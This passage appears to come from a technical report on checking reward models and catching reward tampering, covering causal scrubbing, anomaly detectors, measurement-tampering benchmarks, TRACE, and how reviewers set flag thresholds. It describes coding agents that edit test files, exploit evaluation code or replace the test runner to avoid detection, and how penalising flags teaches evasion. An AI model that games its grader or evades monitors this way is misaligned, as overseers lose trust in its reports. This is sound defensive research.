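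For the reward model, the hypothesis might be that it responds only to whether all the tests pass. The researchers match this feature to some activations in the middle of the network. When they scrub an answer that passes, they use activations from another answer that passes, which may be shorter, have fewer comments or respond to a different request. They treat failing answers the same way. Suppose the average loss on human comparisons is 0.20 for the intact network, 0.69 under random replacement and 0.35 after scrubbing. The share recovered is

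$$\frac{0.69-0.35}{0.69-0.20} = \frac{0.34}{0.49} \approx 69\%.$$

The 0.69 baseline is idealised. A reward model would get this loss by giving both answers the same score, but a real one would do worse under random replacement because it would sometimes score the wrong answer much higher. The choice of baseline affects the percentage recovered. If random replacement gave a loss of 1.50, the same scrubbed loss would count as 88% recovered.

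The missing 31% could have several causes. The reward model might also respond to length, comments or a confident tone. It might score an answer that passes nine of ten tests differently from one that passes none, though the hypothesis treats them as the same. The researchers might have matched the feature to the wrong activations, or missed a second route from the test log to the score. Some of these causes would be harmless. If two answers both pass, for example, it is reasonable to prefer the clearer one. So the result doesn't prove that 31% of the reward model's decisions rest on exploits.

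Even a score of 100% wouldn't show that the grader is sound, because a reward model that responds only to passing tests will give stored answers a high score.

Researchers can look for what the hypothesis leaves out by changing it. If requiring the answers' comments to match as well raised the share to 85%, the reward model would probably be responding to comments or something that tends to accompany them. But researchers could also reach 100% with the hypothesis that everything matters, which permits no replacements and explains nothing. The share is therefore informative only alongside how much the hypothesis requires to match.

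### Brackets and repeated names

Redwood Research tried the method on two small networks. One classifies strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. A string is balanced if every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket in the right order. The researchers began with a deliberately simple hypothesis about three attention heads, which are parts of a network that gather information from different positions in a text. In this hypothesis, two heads compare the numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the third checks the nesting. From earlier work on the network, the researchers already believed that the first two heads also respond to whether the string begins with an opening bracket, so they added this to the hypothesis.

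| Hypothesis | Share recovered |
|---|---|
| Two heads compare the counts and one checks the nesting | 88% |
| The two heads also check the first bracket | 93% |
| The same, with details of how those two heads get their information | 88% |
| The same as the 93% version, with details of how the third head gets its information | 84% |
| Both sets of details | 72% |

Correcting the explanation raised the score. Adding detail lowered it, because a more detailed explanation permits more replacements and has more ways to be wrong. The test of the most detailed version combined activations from up to 51 inputs in a single run.

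The 72% makes the result look better than the loss does. The intact network had a loss of 0.0003, random replacement gave 4.30, and scrubbing under the most detailed hypothesis gave 1.22. A program that always gave a 26% chance that a string was balanced, the true share in the data, would have a loss of only 0.57. The scrubbed network still classified 82% of strings correctly, but it remained very confident, so its mistakes added heavily to the loss.

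The second test concerned induction heads, which help language models continue repeated text. If "Dursley" has already appeared and the model has just read "Durs", an induction head retrieves what followed "Durs" last time and helps predict "ley". In the standard account, an earlier head labels each piece of text with the piece before it, and the induction head finds a label that matches the current piece.

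*causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests this account in a two-layer model. The model's loss was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the induction heads received activations from unrelated text. The scores show how much of this difference each hypothesis recovered:

| Hypothesis | Share recovered |
|---|---|
| The standard account | 35% |
| Other heads in the first layer also contribute, through their average attention to the current and previous pieces | 62% |
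| The search for a match also uses the last three pieces of text | 76% |
| The same, but with four first-layer heads left unscrubbed during the search | 91% |
| The same as the 76% version, but three first-layer heads act as if they looked only at the current piece | 86% |

The last hypothesis scores lower than the one before it but explains more, because it describes what the three heads do instead of leaving them alone. The experiment also shows why the method makes all the replacements together. The standard account's three claims recovered 51%, 79% and 90% when the researchers tested them separately, but only 35% when they tested them jointly. The separate scores alone would have made the account look much more accurate.

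### How a false explanation can pass

The most direct criticism is that errors can cancel out. *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* demonstrates this with a program that should add up a list of numbers but always gives a total that is 2 too high. The last number is either 1 or −1, with equal probability. Under a false hypothesis, the program ignores the last number, so scrubbing may replace it:

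| Replacement of the last number | Probability | Error before scrubbing | Error after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same value | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 1 becomes −1 | 25% | 2 | 0 |
| −1 becomes 1 | 25% | 2 | 4 |

The average error is 2 before and after, so the false hypothesis recovers 100%. This is more likely with a network that performs badly, such as a reward model that often disagrees with people, because random replacements can then correct some of its errors.

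Comparing the error on each input separately would expose the problem, since scrubbing changed it in half of the cases. But in a discussion of the post, a defender of averages points out that networks contain some random noise. A case-by-case comparison would penalise an explanation for not reproducing that noise, even if it correctly described why the network usually succeeds. This argument is reasonable if the aim is to explain average performance, but it is less reassuring for a grader, because training will select whichever answers the grader overrates.

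Averages also hide rare behaviour. Suppose that in one comparison out of 1,000, the reward model prefers an answer because it contains a certain phrase. Even if scrubbing changed the loss on that comparison by 5, the average would change by only 0.005, about 1% of the gap between the intact and random losses in the earlier example. An assistant that discovered the phrase could use it in every answer.

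The choice of data causes a related problem. If every correct answer in the data passes its tests and every incorrect one fails, the two hypotheses permit the same replacements and get the same score. Scrubbing then can't distinguish correctness from passing the tests any better than the rankings could. It can help only if the data includes cases where the two differ, such as stored answers. Redwood Research acknowledges this limitation. It also acknowledges that a replacement must come from another input with exactly the same feature, so if only one answer in the data contains a particular forged log, no other answer can replace it.

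Some hypotheses pass because they are too vague. The critics' example is a program that compares two numbers from 1 to 9 by checking whether $1/x_0 < 1/x_1$. The hypothesis that it checks whether $x_0 > x_1$ gets a perfect score because the two checks agree on all such numbers, although they disagree on 1 and −1. Similarly, a reward model that reads the test log and one that looks for the word "passed" may both fit the hypothesis about passing tests until an assistant forges a log.

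A false explanation can even make a network look better than it is. In a hypothetical game, a model must either guess an unpredictable bit or answer "I don't know", which scores 0. A correct guess scores 2 in easy rounds and 10 in hard rounds, while a wrong guess scores −1 in easy rounds and −20 in hard rounds. The model guesses in easy rounds and answers "I don't know" in hard ones, which averages 0.25 if half the rounds are hard. If someone hypothesises that the model knows the correct answer in hard rounds, scrubbing will replace half of its hard-round answers with easy-round guesses that happen to be correct for the hard round. The average score then rises to about 2.6, even though the model can't predict the bit.

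Like any proxy, the share recovered can mislead people who optimise it. This matters because Chan and colleagues considered letting a program search for explanations automatically. They suggested letting an adversary add details to each hypothesis and checking whether the score changes sharply. They thought this might catch false explanations like the one in the game, but it remained a proposal, partly because they had no general way to combine two explanations whose graphs have different shapes.

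### The work involved

Someone also has to write the hypothesis. The researchers had already studied the bracket network by other means but still had to refine their hypothesis as they tested it. A reward model with billions of parameters would have far more parts to match to a hypothesis, and in the worst case the computation required grows exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's developers, later wrote in a review of Redwood Research's post that the method had produced mainly negative results about interpretability, which helped persuade the group to stop working on it. Shlegeris thought few others had adopted scrubbing because it is annoying to implement and makes explanations look bad. A reply listed several successful uses, all on very small models. Shlegeris had also written of the scores, "I don't really know what those numbers mean."

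Shlegeris proposed judging an explanation by whether it helps with a practical task, such as finding inputs that make a model fail. For example, if researchers believe that a reward model responds to passing tests and not to correctness, they should be able to write bad answers that it overrates. Success would be stronger evidence for the explanation than a score of 69%, and would also give developers an example to use when fixing the reward model.

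### Activation patching and causal abstraction

Researchers often use simpler replacements to find which parts of a network matter. In activation patching, they run the network on two inputs and copy one part's activations from the first run into the second. If the first input is an answer with passing tests, the second is one with failing tests, and the copying raises the second's score, that part probably carries information about the tests. This is quicker than scrubbing and doesn't require a full explanation, but it doesn't show how much of the network's behaviour the part accounts for. Path patching, a variant, changes only what one part passes to another along a chosen route.

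Causal abstraction is closer to scrubbing, because it also matches the nodes of an explanation to parts of a network. In scrubbing, researchers make replacements that should leave performance unchanged, while causal abstraction also lets them change the feature, for example from "tests fail" to "tests pass", and check that the network's output changes as the explanation predicts. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* notes that researchers still have to work out which hypotheses to test, and may miss the real structure if they choose the wrong ones.

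A single score can also fail to show which fault an explanation has. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* uses separate statistical tests to check whether a proposed part of the network preserves the behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to that part, and whether the part contains anything unnecessary. It applies these tests to six explanations from earlier research.

### Editing a reward model without explaining it

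Developers may be able to repair a grader from the inside without a complete explanation of what it responds to. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) first tested eight open reward models on pairs of answers that differ in one kind of exploit, such as citing a fake authority or leaving out necessary caveats. In the pairs about law, policy and compliance, the two answers have nearly the same length, so length can't explain the choice. On average, the reward models preferred the better answer in 68% to 84% of pairs, but they had serious weaknesses on some exploits. GRM-Llama-3.2, for example, chose correctly in 74% of all pairs but in only 21% of those where the worse answer left out necessary caveats.

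A reward model of this type turns its last layer of activations, $h$, into a score by multiplying each number by a weight and adding up the results, which gives $r = w^\top h$. For each exploit they wanted to fix, Liu and colleagues took the pairs that had fooled the reward model. They subtracted the good answer's activations from the bad answer's and averaged the differences. This gave a direction that the reward model associates with successful cheating. With three or four such directions for each model, they changed the weights to

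$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w,$$

where $Pw$ is the part of $w$ that lies along those directions, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the edit. Suppose there are two weights, 3 and 4, and the exploit affects only the first activation. An edit with $\alpha = 1$ changes the weights to 0 and 4, so the exploit no longer affects the score. With $\alpha = 1.25$ they become −0.75 and 4, so the reward model now penalises it. The strengths that the researchers chose ranged from 1.1 to 2.5.

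The share of correct choices on the targeted exploits rose by 15 to 36 percentage points, depending on the model. All eight models gained more than they did from fine-tuning on the same kind of examples. The side effects were mostly small. According to the paper's text, every model improved on the other exploits, but the paper's table shows drops of 0.4 to 1.9 points for three models. On a separate benchmark, GRM-Llama-3.2's score for judging mathematics fell from 36% to 29%, though it improved greatly on chat.

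The directions overlapped with a general preference for elaborate, confident writing, but removing that preference alone didn't help on average. The edit therefore removes something more, and people can use it without knowing exactly what, which is also a weakness. The method needs examples of each exploit, and Liu and colleagues didn't train an assistant against the edited reward models. Such training could lead the assistant to exploits that lie along other directions.

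### Less emphasis on complete explanations

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both moved towards practical uses of this kind. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand fully how networks work. Over the past year, it has put more effort into research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so developers need ways to monitor internal activity. Another is that Anthropic increasingly has to investigate why its models misbehaved in particular incidents. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025).

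These decisions don't prove that complete explanations are impossible, but they mean fewer people are trying to write the kind of hypothesis that scrubbing tests. Narrower claims about an incident still need testing. If investigators conclude that a model deleted a file because it believed the file was temporary, they can replace the activations that supposedly represent that belief and see whether the model still deletes the file.

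### Scrubbing and tampering

Chan and colleagues did not apply causal scrubbing to reward tampering or to a reward model, and it appears that no published study has. They hoped that later versions could help detect deception by comparing the explanations for why a trusted model and an untrusted one take similar actions. The experiments on brackets and repeated text show that the method can expose a poor explanation of a small network, but they are not evidence that it can find tampering in a large one.

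One obstacle would be the rarity of tampering. The model in Anthropic's 2024 experiment changed its own reward in about one trial in 730, so an explanation that left out tampering could still recover nearly all of the model's average performance. Researchers would need data with many more cases of tampering, along with similar cases where the model did not change its reward.

With such data, scrubbing might help to distinguish habit from reward-seeking. Suppose a coding assistant often edits test files. It might do so out of habit, whenever it has permission, regardless of the effect on its score. To test this, researchers could swap activations between projects where an edit would raise the score and projects where it wouldn't, as long as the assistant has permission in both. If its choices in individual projects stayed the same, that would support the habit explanation. If it began to edit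 test files where this wouldn't raise the score, or stopped where it would, information about the score must have been affecting its choices.

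## Anomaly triggers for human review

An anomaly trigger is a rule that sends an individual case to human review when a detector flags it as unlike cases the developers trust. Causal scrubbing, by contrast, tests an explanation of how a network behaves across many inputs. It isn't designed to tell developers whether the coding assistant's latest perfect score came from working code or from an edited test file.

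### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that protects a diamond by operating a vault full of sensors and machinery. The owner can watch the room through a camera but can't follow the AI's plans. The AI uses a predictor, a model trained to predict what the camera will show if a given plan is carried out. People judge some of these predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate their judgements, and the AI searches for plans whose videos this second model rates highly.

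Some of those plans keep the diamond safe. Others let a thief take it but leave a fake in its place, or interfere with the camera. The video shows a diamond in every case, so people judge all these plans equally good.

More cameras would make the deception harder, and Christiano and colleagues favour many independent sensors. But they don't want to depend on them, because a sophisticated enough plan might fool every sensor. They also think it's dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect a diamond from the AI that is supposed to guard it.

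The predictor itself might provide better evidence, because to predict what a fooled camera will show, it probably has to represent that something has fooled the camera. Developers could add a reporter, an extra part of the network that uses the predictor's internal information to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

Developers can train the reporter only on cases simple enough for people to know the answer. A reporter that translates what the predictor represents would do well on these cases, but so would one that works out what a person would believe after watching the video. The two give different answers only when people are wrong, which never happens in the training cases if the labels are correct. If some labels are wrong, training favours the reporter that imitates people, because it reproduces their mistakes.

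### Good measurements with unusual causes

A trigger's task is simpler than a reporter's because it only has to detect that a good measurement came about in an unusual way. A person can then find out what happened. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up to the vault thought experiment, proposes detecting such cases by explaining the predictor's normal behaviour.

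Developers would collect cases where the camera shows a diamond and the diamond really is there. They would then explain why the predictor expects to see it, perhaps because light keeps reflecting off the same stable object. For each new plan, they would check whether this explanation still accounts for the predicted video. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, even a perfect copy, the picture stays the same but the explanation fails, because the picture now depends on the thief's work and not on the diamond's stability.

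In symbols, let $f(x)$ be some property of the model's output on a case $x$, such as how strongly it predicts that the diamond will appear. Let $D$ be the trusted cases. For a new case $x^*$, the detector should estimate how much of the difference

$$f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}_{x\in D}[f(x)]$$

comes from the factors that normally make $f$ vary, and how much comes from something new.

This differs from looking for strange inputs. A request to sort invoices by date in the Ethiopian calendar may be unlike anything in the trusted set, and the assistant could still solve it in the usual way. But an ordinary request could lead it to edit the test file.

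The proposal depends on a precise definition of an explanation, which the Alignment Research Center didn't yet have. The center suggested that causal scrubbing might provide one, but warned that finding explanations for large networks might be impossible. The detectors researchers have tested so far use simpler measures instead, such as the distance between a case's activations and those of trusted cases.

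### Detecting tampered measurements

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) turned the vault problem into an experiment in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. They built four datasets in which every case has several yes-or-no measurements. The measurements always match the truth in the trusted cases, but in the untrusted cases all of them can be positive even though the desired outcome didn't happen. They call such a case a fake positive, and a case with positive measurements and a good outcome a real positive.

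| Dataset | Desired outcome | Measurements | Trusted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A list in a short program still contains a diamond object | The greatest shine and hardness in the list, and its printed contents | Programs made only of simple actions |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story reaches its profit target | The bank's website, a call to the bank and a check of transactions | Simply written stories with less variety |
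| Text properties | A text meets the last of several conditions | Three features of a rewritten version of the text | Texts with a separate set of conditions |
| Function correctness | A function does what its description asks | Between 5 and 10 tests | Functions of at most four lines |

In one fake positive from the vault dataset, the program removes the diamond but leaves a rock of the same hardness. It also replaces the functions that report the greatest shine and print the list, so all three measurements are positive.

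The detector has to give real positives higher scores than fake ones, but it never learns which untrusted cases are fake. Roger and colleagues began by training a language model to predict the measurements, in the hope that it would also represent the true outcome. They then tried several ways to extract that information:

- **Evidence of tampering.** If one camera shows a diamond and another shows an empty room, something has probably interfered with a camera. A probe, which is a simple classifier that reads a network's activations, learns to recognise cases with conflicting measurements. It may then also recognise tampering that fooled every measurement.
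- **Dirtiness.** A probe learns to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted ones. It doesn't know which untrusted positives are fake, but the fake ones may look stranger to it.
- **Concept erasure.** The researchers remove the information about whether all the measurements are positive from the activations, then train a probe on trusted cases. The probe may have to rely on the true outcome instead.
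- **Exclusion fine-tuning.** The model learns to predict whether all the measurements will be positive, but the researchers leave out the untrusted cases where they are. This gives it less reason to treat successful tampering as a good outcome.

The measure of success was AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen real positive scores higher than a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

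On the vault dataset, the probe for evidence of tampering scored 0.93, the dirtiness probe 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. All three did better than simple baselines. The paper describes these scores as almost matching those of a probe trained on the true outcomes in its discussion, but as not close to them in its results section.

The evidence probe also did best on the stories, though it was far from perfect, and exclusion fine-tuning performed poorly. On text properties, the evidence probe beat the baselines but did much worse than the probe trained on the truth. On function correctness, no method beat the baselines.

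Function correctness is the dataset most like the coding assistant's work, so its result is the most discouraging for developers. One reason for the poor result may be that a function that fails some tests usually just has an ordinary bug, so conflicting test results aren't good evidence of tampering. The underlying model was also poor at predicting the tests, and may not have represented whether the function was correct.

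Training could also remove the conflicting measurements that the best probe relies on, because an agent that earns reward only when every measurement is positive will learn to avoid producing them. To supply them, Roger and colleagues suggest having people create examples of partial tampering, or training a copy of the agent in a safe environment with a smaller penalty for conflicting measurements. They used fixed datasets, so their scores don't show how well the detectors would work against an agent learning to evade them.

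### Later tests with mixed results

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, which included Alice, and to use a faulty shortcut when it contained a name from another group, which included Bob. Anomaly detectors learned from easy questions with names from Alice's group, then had to pick out the cases from Bob's group among harder questions with new names.

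An earlier version of the task used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed by flagging any name other than Alice. Adding more names made detection harder on most tasks, which suggests that some of the earlier success came from the names.

One of the simplest detectors uses the Mahalanobis distance. If $\mu$ is the average activation over trusted cases and $\Sigma$ describes how those activations vary, the distance of a new activation $h$ is

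$$d(h)=\sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}.$$

The formula measures each difference relative to how much trusted cases normally vary in that direction. A difference of 2 adds little if they typically vary by 10, but a lot if they vary by only 0.1.

The researchers tried many detectors on two models, Mistral 7B and the more capable Llama 3.1 8B. These are the AUROC scores on four of the tasks:

| Task | Mistral, average detector | Mistral, best detector | Llama, average detector | Llama, best detector |
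|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

The best scores overstate how well the detectors would work in practice, because the researchers needed the correct labels to identify the best detector. Developers who wanted to catch a new kind of tampering wouldn't have those labels. The population task was also unusually hard, since the correct answers shifted from "true" on the easy questions to "false" on the hard ones. But detectors also did badly on the sentiment task, even though the models had clearly learned the shortcut.

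Detection was worse on Llama overall, which Johnston and colleagues found was generally associated with weaker learning of the shortcuts. Two models are too few to show that more capable models are harder to check.

Bob's shortcut sometimes gave the right answer, and the detectors worked about as well in those cases. This is useful for finding answers produced for unusual reasons, not just wrong answers. It also means reviewers shouldn't dismiss a flag just because the answer is correct.

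### Cheaper warning signs

Developers can also build triggers from signals that don't require access to a model's activations, such as disagreement between graders. If the test program accepts a function and an AI judge marks it wrong, at least one of them is mistaken. Hidden tests are an easy way to find such disagreement, and Gabor and colleagues suggest using them as a first filter to reduce the number of calls to an AI judge. But their agents sometimes cheated and still failed some visible tests, so a trigger that checks only successful runs would miss these attempts. Graders that share a weakness may also agree on the wrong verdict.

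A large gap between visible and hidden test scores is more informative than a single failed test. In *SpecBench* (2026), the visible tests check each feature of a program separately, while the hidden tests combine features as a user would. All the leading coding agents did extremely well on the visible tests, but the gap grew by 28 percentage points with each tenfold increase in code size. *SpecBench* uses this gap to measure reward hacking, but honest mistakes could cause some of the gap, especially in large programs where features interact.

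*BAITBENCH* (2026) gave agents machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts and found that most runs scored at least slightly worse on new data. A trigger that responded to any such drop would flag most honest runs too. The drop was much larger in runs that an AI judge labelled as cheating. The judge had seen the scores on new data, so this comparison shows that its labels make sense but doesn't independently test how well the drop detects cheating.

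A sudden jump in the score can also be a warning. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) mentions a Sakana AI system that was meant to speed up programs for graphics chips. It appeared to make them a hundred times faster by exploiting the evaluation code to bypass the correctness check. The size of the improvement was a reason to investigate, though real discoveries can also produce jumps. A slower exploit might not produce one, as with the agent that evaded Uesato and colleagues' detector by moving each block a little at a time.

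The main contribution of Wang, Joshi and colleagues is a test for answers that needed suspiciously little reasoning. Their method, TRACE, cuts off a model's written reasoning at several points and makes it answer immediately. If the model can already earn the reward near the start, the rest of the reasoning may be for show. These invented figures illustrate the difference:

| Share of the reasoning kept | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Average |
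|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward from an honest solution | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.36 |
| Reward from a shortcut | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.96 |

TRACE uses the area under this curve, which is close to the average. It flags answers that score above the model's average from before reinforcement learning, on the assumption that the model didn't cheat then.

In one experiment, the researchers disguised the answer to each maths problem as the problem's ID number. They used the F1 score to compare TRACE with an AI monitor that read the full reasoning. This score is high only if a detector catches most cheating and raises few false alarms. TRACE reached almost 1, while the monitor levelled off near 0.7. In a similar coding experiment, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor less than 0.1.

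The length of the reasoning was not a useful signal, because a model can write a long, plausible explanation for an answer it already has. TRACE had nothing to cut in the case of one small model, which stopped writing any reasoning before it exploited a loophole. A model that honestly learns to solve problems with less reasoning might also cross the threshold, although the honest models in these experiments didn't show a rising score.

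### Why most flags can be false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if tampering is rare enough. Suppose developers run a million episodes and the agent tampers in 0.1% of them. There are 1,000 tampered episodes and 999,000 honest ones:

| Setting | Tampering caught | False-alarm rate | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 90% | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
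| Strict | 50% | 0.01% | 500 | 100 | 83% |

With the loose setting, reviewers find one tampered episode for every 11 false alarms. With the strict setting, most flags are real, but half of the tampering gets through. In general, if the agent tampers in a share $p$ of episodes, and the detector catches a share $c$ of these and flags a share $a$ of honest ones, then

$$P(\text{tampered}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{pc}{pc+(1-p)a}.$$

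AUROC doesn't depend on $p$, so developers can't use it alone to work out how many of their flags will be correct. The detector for alignment tampering that Hahm and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 0.74 but a false-positive rate of 56%. A detector with that rate would flag about 560,000 of the honest episodes in this example. Its flags could still be useful as a group. Among the prompts it flagged most confidently, the most common pair of words was "can you", the phrase that triggered the planted habit. An investigator could find that pattern without trusting any single flag.

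Developers also need enough honest cases to measure a low false-alarm rate. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) set each monitor to flag 2% of honest episodes, in which models that had not yet learned to cheat passed ordinary coding tasks. One benchmark had 187 such episodes, so 2% was about four. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.01% would average one false alarm in 10,000 honest episodes, so developers would need several times that many episodes to measure the rate reliably.

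A detector can also catch a larger share of tampering by some models than by others. With its threshold fixed, one monitor in that study caught 86% of one model's hacks but only 61% of those by a group of models with different training. According to the study, such differences arise mainly because the models cheated on different tasks. A catch rate measured on one set of tasks may therefore be a poor estimate of the rate on another.

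### Setting the threshold

The best threshold depends on how many episodes people can review. Suppose reviewers have time for 2,000 of the million episodes. If they chose 2,000 of the 10,890 loose flags at random, they would find about 165 tampered episodes. With the strict setting, they could review all 600 flags, find 500 tampered episodes, and still have time for 1,400 more reviews.

If both settings come from the same detector, reviewers can start with the highest scores and continue until they run out of time. The first 600 cases would contain 500 tampered episodes. Even if the scores were no help in ranking the remaining loose flags, the next 1,400 would contain about 54 more. With time for 11,000 reviews, the team could examine every loose flag and find all 900.

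Hiring more reviewers isn't always worthwhile. If a review takes 20 minutes and a missed case takes 10 hours to repair, a review saves time on average only when the chance of tampering exceeds about 3%. If a missed case could cause serious harm, the threshold would be much lower, and developers should hire more reviewers or restrict what the agent can do.

Roger and colleagues tried setting a threshold without knowing which cases were fake. They treated the scores of the positive cases in the vault dataset as a mixture of two bell curves, with the lower one representing fake positives. They aimed to let through 5% of the fakes, and the two best probes let through 3.8% and 3.5%. But at least a tenth of the untrusted cases in that dataset were fake positives. If only one in 1,000 were fake, the lower curve might be too small to distinguish from unusual honest cases.

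Using several detectors in sequence can reduce the false alarms that people see. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that starts with probes of a model's activations, then uses an AI reviewer and automated investigations, and ends with a human response. Suppose a second detector examines the 10,890 loose flags and keeps 90% of the real ones and 1% of the false ones. People would then review 810 real cases and about 100 false alarms.

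This calculation assumes that the detectors make independent mistakes. In Johnston and colleagues' experiments, the scores of several activation-based detectors were correlated across tasks and layers, by up to 0.99. If two detectors respond to the same features, the second may repeat most of the first one's false alarms. Combining an activation-based detector with one based on the effects of changing activations didn't improve the results either, even though their scores were less correlated.

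### What reviewers need to see

A reviewer who has only the assistant's summary and test log may be fooled by the same tampering that fooled the grader. Wen and colleagues' experiments show how easily people can accept persuasive but wrong work. Reading the assistant's reasoning may not help either. In one TRACE experiment, the grader accepted any negative number as correct, so the model worked through each problem plausibly and added a minus sign to its answer.

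Reviewers therefore need evidence that the system didn't produce and couldn't change. For the invoice request, the sandbox could keep its own list of the files the assistant edited, so reviewers could see whether the assistant changed the tests. A separate machine could run the function on new invoices and against a clean copy of the tests to check whether it works without those changes.

Roger and colleagues expect separate checks to work for concrete results that people can observe soon after an action. In their example, an AI that runs a power plant could appear to generate electricity by buying it elsewhere or hacking the meters, but people could check the fuel, the equipment and the grid separately. Such checks would be much less useful for an AI that does research whose value nobody can judge for years.

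Reviewers make mistakes too. If they wrongly approved one in five of the 900 tampered episodes that the loose setting flagged, they would catch only 720. Developers can measure the reviewers' error rate by occasionally adding cases whose answer they know, including tampered ones. Without such cases, nobody would notice if a reviewer who had just seen a long run of false alarms approved the next flagged episode too quickly, as might happen.

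### Checking what the trigger misses

Reviewing only flagged episodes can't show how much tampering the detector misses. If reviewers confirm 900 real cases, there might be another 100 among the unflagged episodes or another 10,000. Developers need to review a random sample of unflagged episodes to estimate the number.

Random checks are a poor way to find the last few rare cases. With the loose setting, the 989,110 unflagged episodes include 100 tampered ones, so a sample of 3,000 has only about a 26% chance of containing any. Random checks are much better at revealing that a detector has stopped working. If the agent found a new exploit that the detector never flags and used it in 1% of episodes, a sample of the same size would contain about 30 examples. Reviewers would need the same independent evidence for these checks, since a tampered episode that wasn't flagged may look fine.

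OpenAI lists audits of its current internal traffic alongside red-teaming and tests that use recorded incidents and simulated attacks. The audits can reveal problems that nobody has recorded, while tests on recorded incidents measure whether monitors still catch known ones.

Developers should repeat these checks for each new model, because a detector that worked on the last one may not work on the next. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI tested frontier models before release and found that many of the properties that make them possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that researchers still poorly understand how well many monitoring techniques work.

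### When flags become a training signal

Developers may want to penalise the agent whenever a detector raises a flag. This can reduce tampering, but it also rewards tampering that the detector misses and can teach the model to hide what it is doing. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that Goodhart's law applies to any diagnostic that developers use as a penalty or as a signal to stop training.

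Suppose the agent tampers in 1,000 episodes. In 900 it edits the test file, which the detector always flags, and in 100 it replaces the program that runs the tests, which the detector never flags. After training with a penalty for flags, the agent might edit the test file in 10 episodes and replace the program in 990. Flags would fall from 900 to 10, although the agent would tamper as often as before.

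The kind of error a detector makes matters more than its overall accuracy. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* compares probes and AI judges with simulated monitors, which are made by randomly flipping correct labels so that 90%, 70% or 50% remain right. A simulated monitor with 70% accuracy flags 70% of cheating episodes and 30% of honest ones. If each flag subtracts 1 point from the agent's reward, a cheating episode loses 0.4 points more on average than an honest one, and the agent can't shrink that difference by cheating in another way. A real monitor with the same accuracy might always miss one kind of cheating, which the agent could learn to use every time.

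Discarding flagged episodes is milder than penalising them, since the agent isn't directly punished for being caught. Roger and colleagues suggest that developers might prevent tampering by removing a fixed percentage of the most suspicious episodes. Losing some honest work this way does little harm in training. But tampering that the detector misses is still rewarded, so training can make it more common.

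Developers can avoid some of this pressure by using flags to repair the grader, for example by making test files read-only once reviewers find that the model edits them. They can also keep one detector out of training. If penalties greatly reduce flags from the detector used in training but not from the separate one, the model has probably learned to evade the first detector. The separate detector remains useful only as long as developers don't use it to choose between versions of the model.
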